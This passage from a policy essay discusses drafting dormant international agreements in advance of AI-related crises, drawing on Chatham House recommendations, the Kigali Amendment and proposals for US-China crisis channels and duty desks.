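Governments can also draft arrangements now and bring them into force only when a crisis makes them acceptable. Wilkinson and colleagues, in their recommendations for Chatham House, call these "off-the-shelf" or "dormant" agreements. Their example is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, an agreement to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, which are gases used in refrigerators. American officials had a full draft ready years before enough countries would accept it, so the final agreement came relatively quickly.

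Such a draft needs its main duties and wording settled in advance, and it should come in separate parts so that leaders can use the ones that fit the crisis. Wilkinson and colleagues would add pre-agreed red lines. Crossing one would trigger a specific procedure, such as sharing reports on a threat from AI-designed biological weapons. Governments could do much of the drafting without settling their hardest disputes, because signing would come later.

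Leicht wants something similar, though he is more doubtful about ambitious plans. He expects leaders to make the important decisions in emergency meetings with hastily assembled advisers, so he wants narrow proposals that such a meeting could adopt quickly. He cites the peace settlement after the First World War as a warning of what happens without them. Angry publics dominated the talks, the negotiators sidelined the experts, and the settlement helped to destabilise Europe.

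The United States and China would benefit from drafting measures they can't accept yet and keeping them on file. These could include rules for telling each other about malfunctioning military drones, a temporary halt to a dangerous kind of test, or terms on which other countries could join the channel. After a collision at sea, the two presidents might accept within a week a proposal their officials had argued about for years.

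But a draft is a poor substitute for the channel. A dormant agreement can commit each side to running a duty desk, but the staff would still need training to read a technical notice in Mandarin at any hour. The contact list will go out of date unless somebody calls the numbers, and the two sides would still have to exchange authentication keys before the crisis. Wilkinson and colleagues themselves want governments to set up diplomatic back-channels and expert networks now, alongside the drafts.
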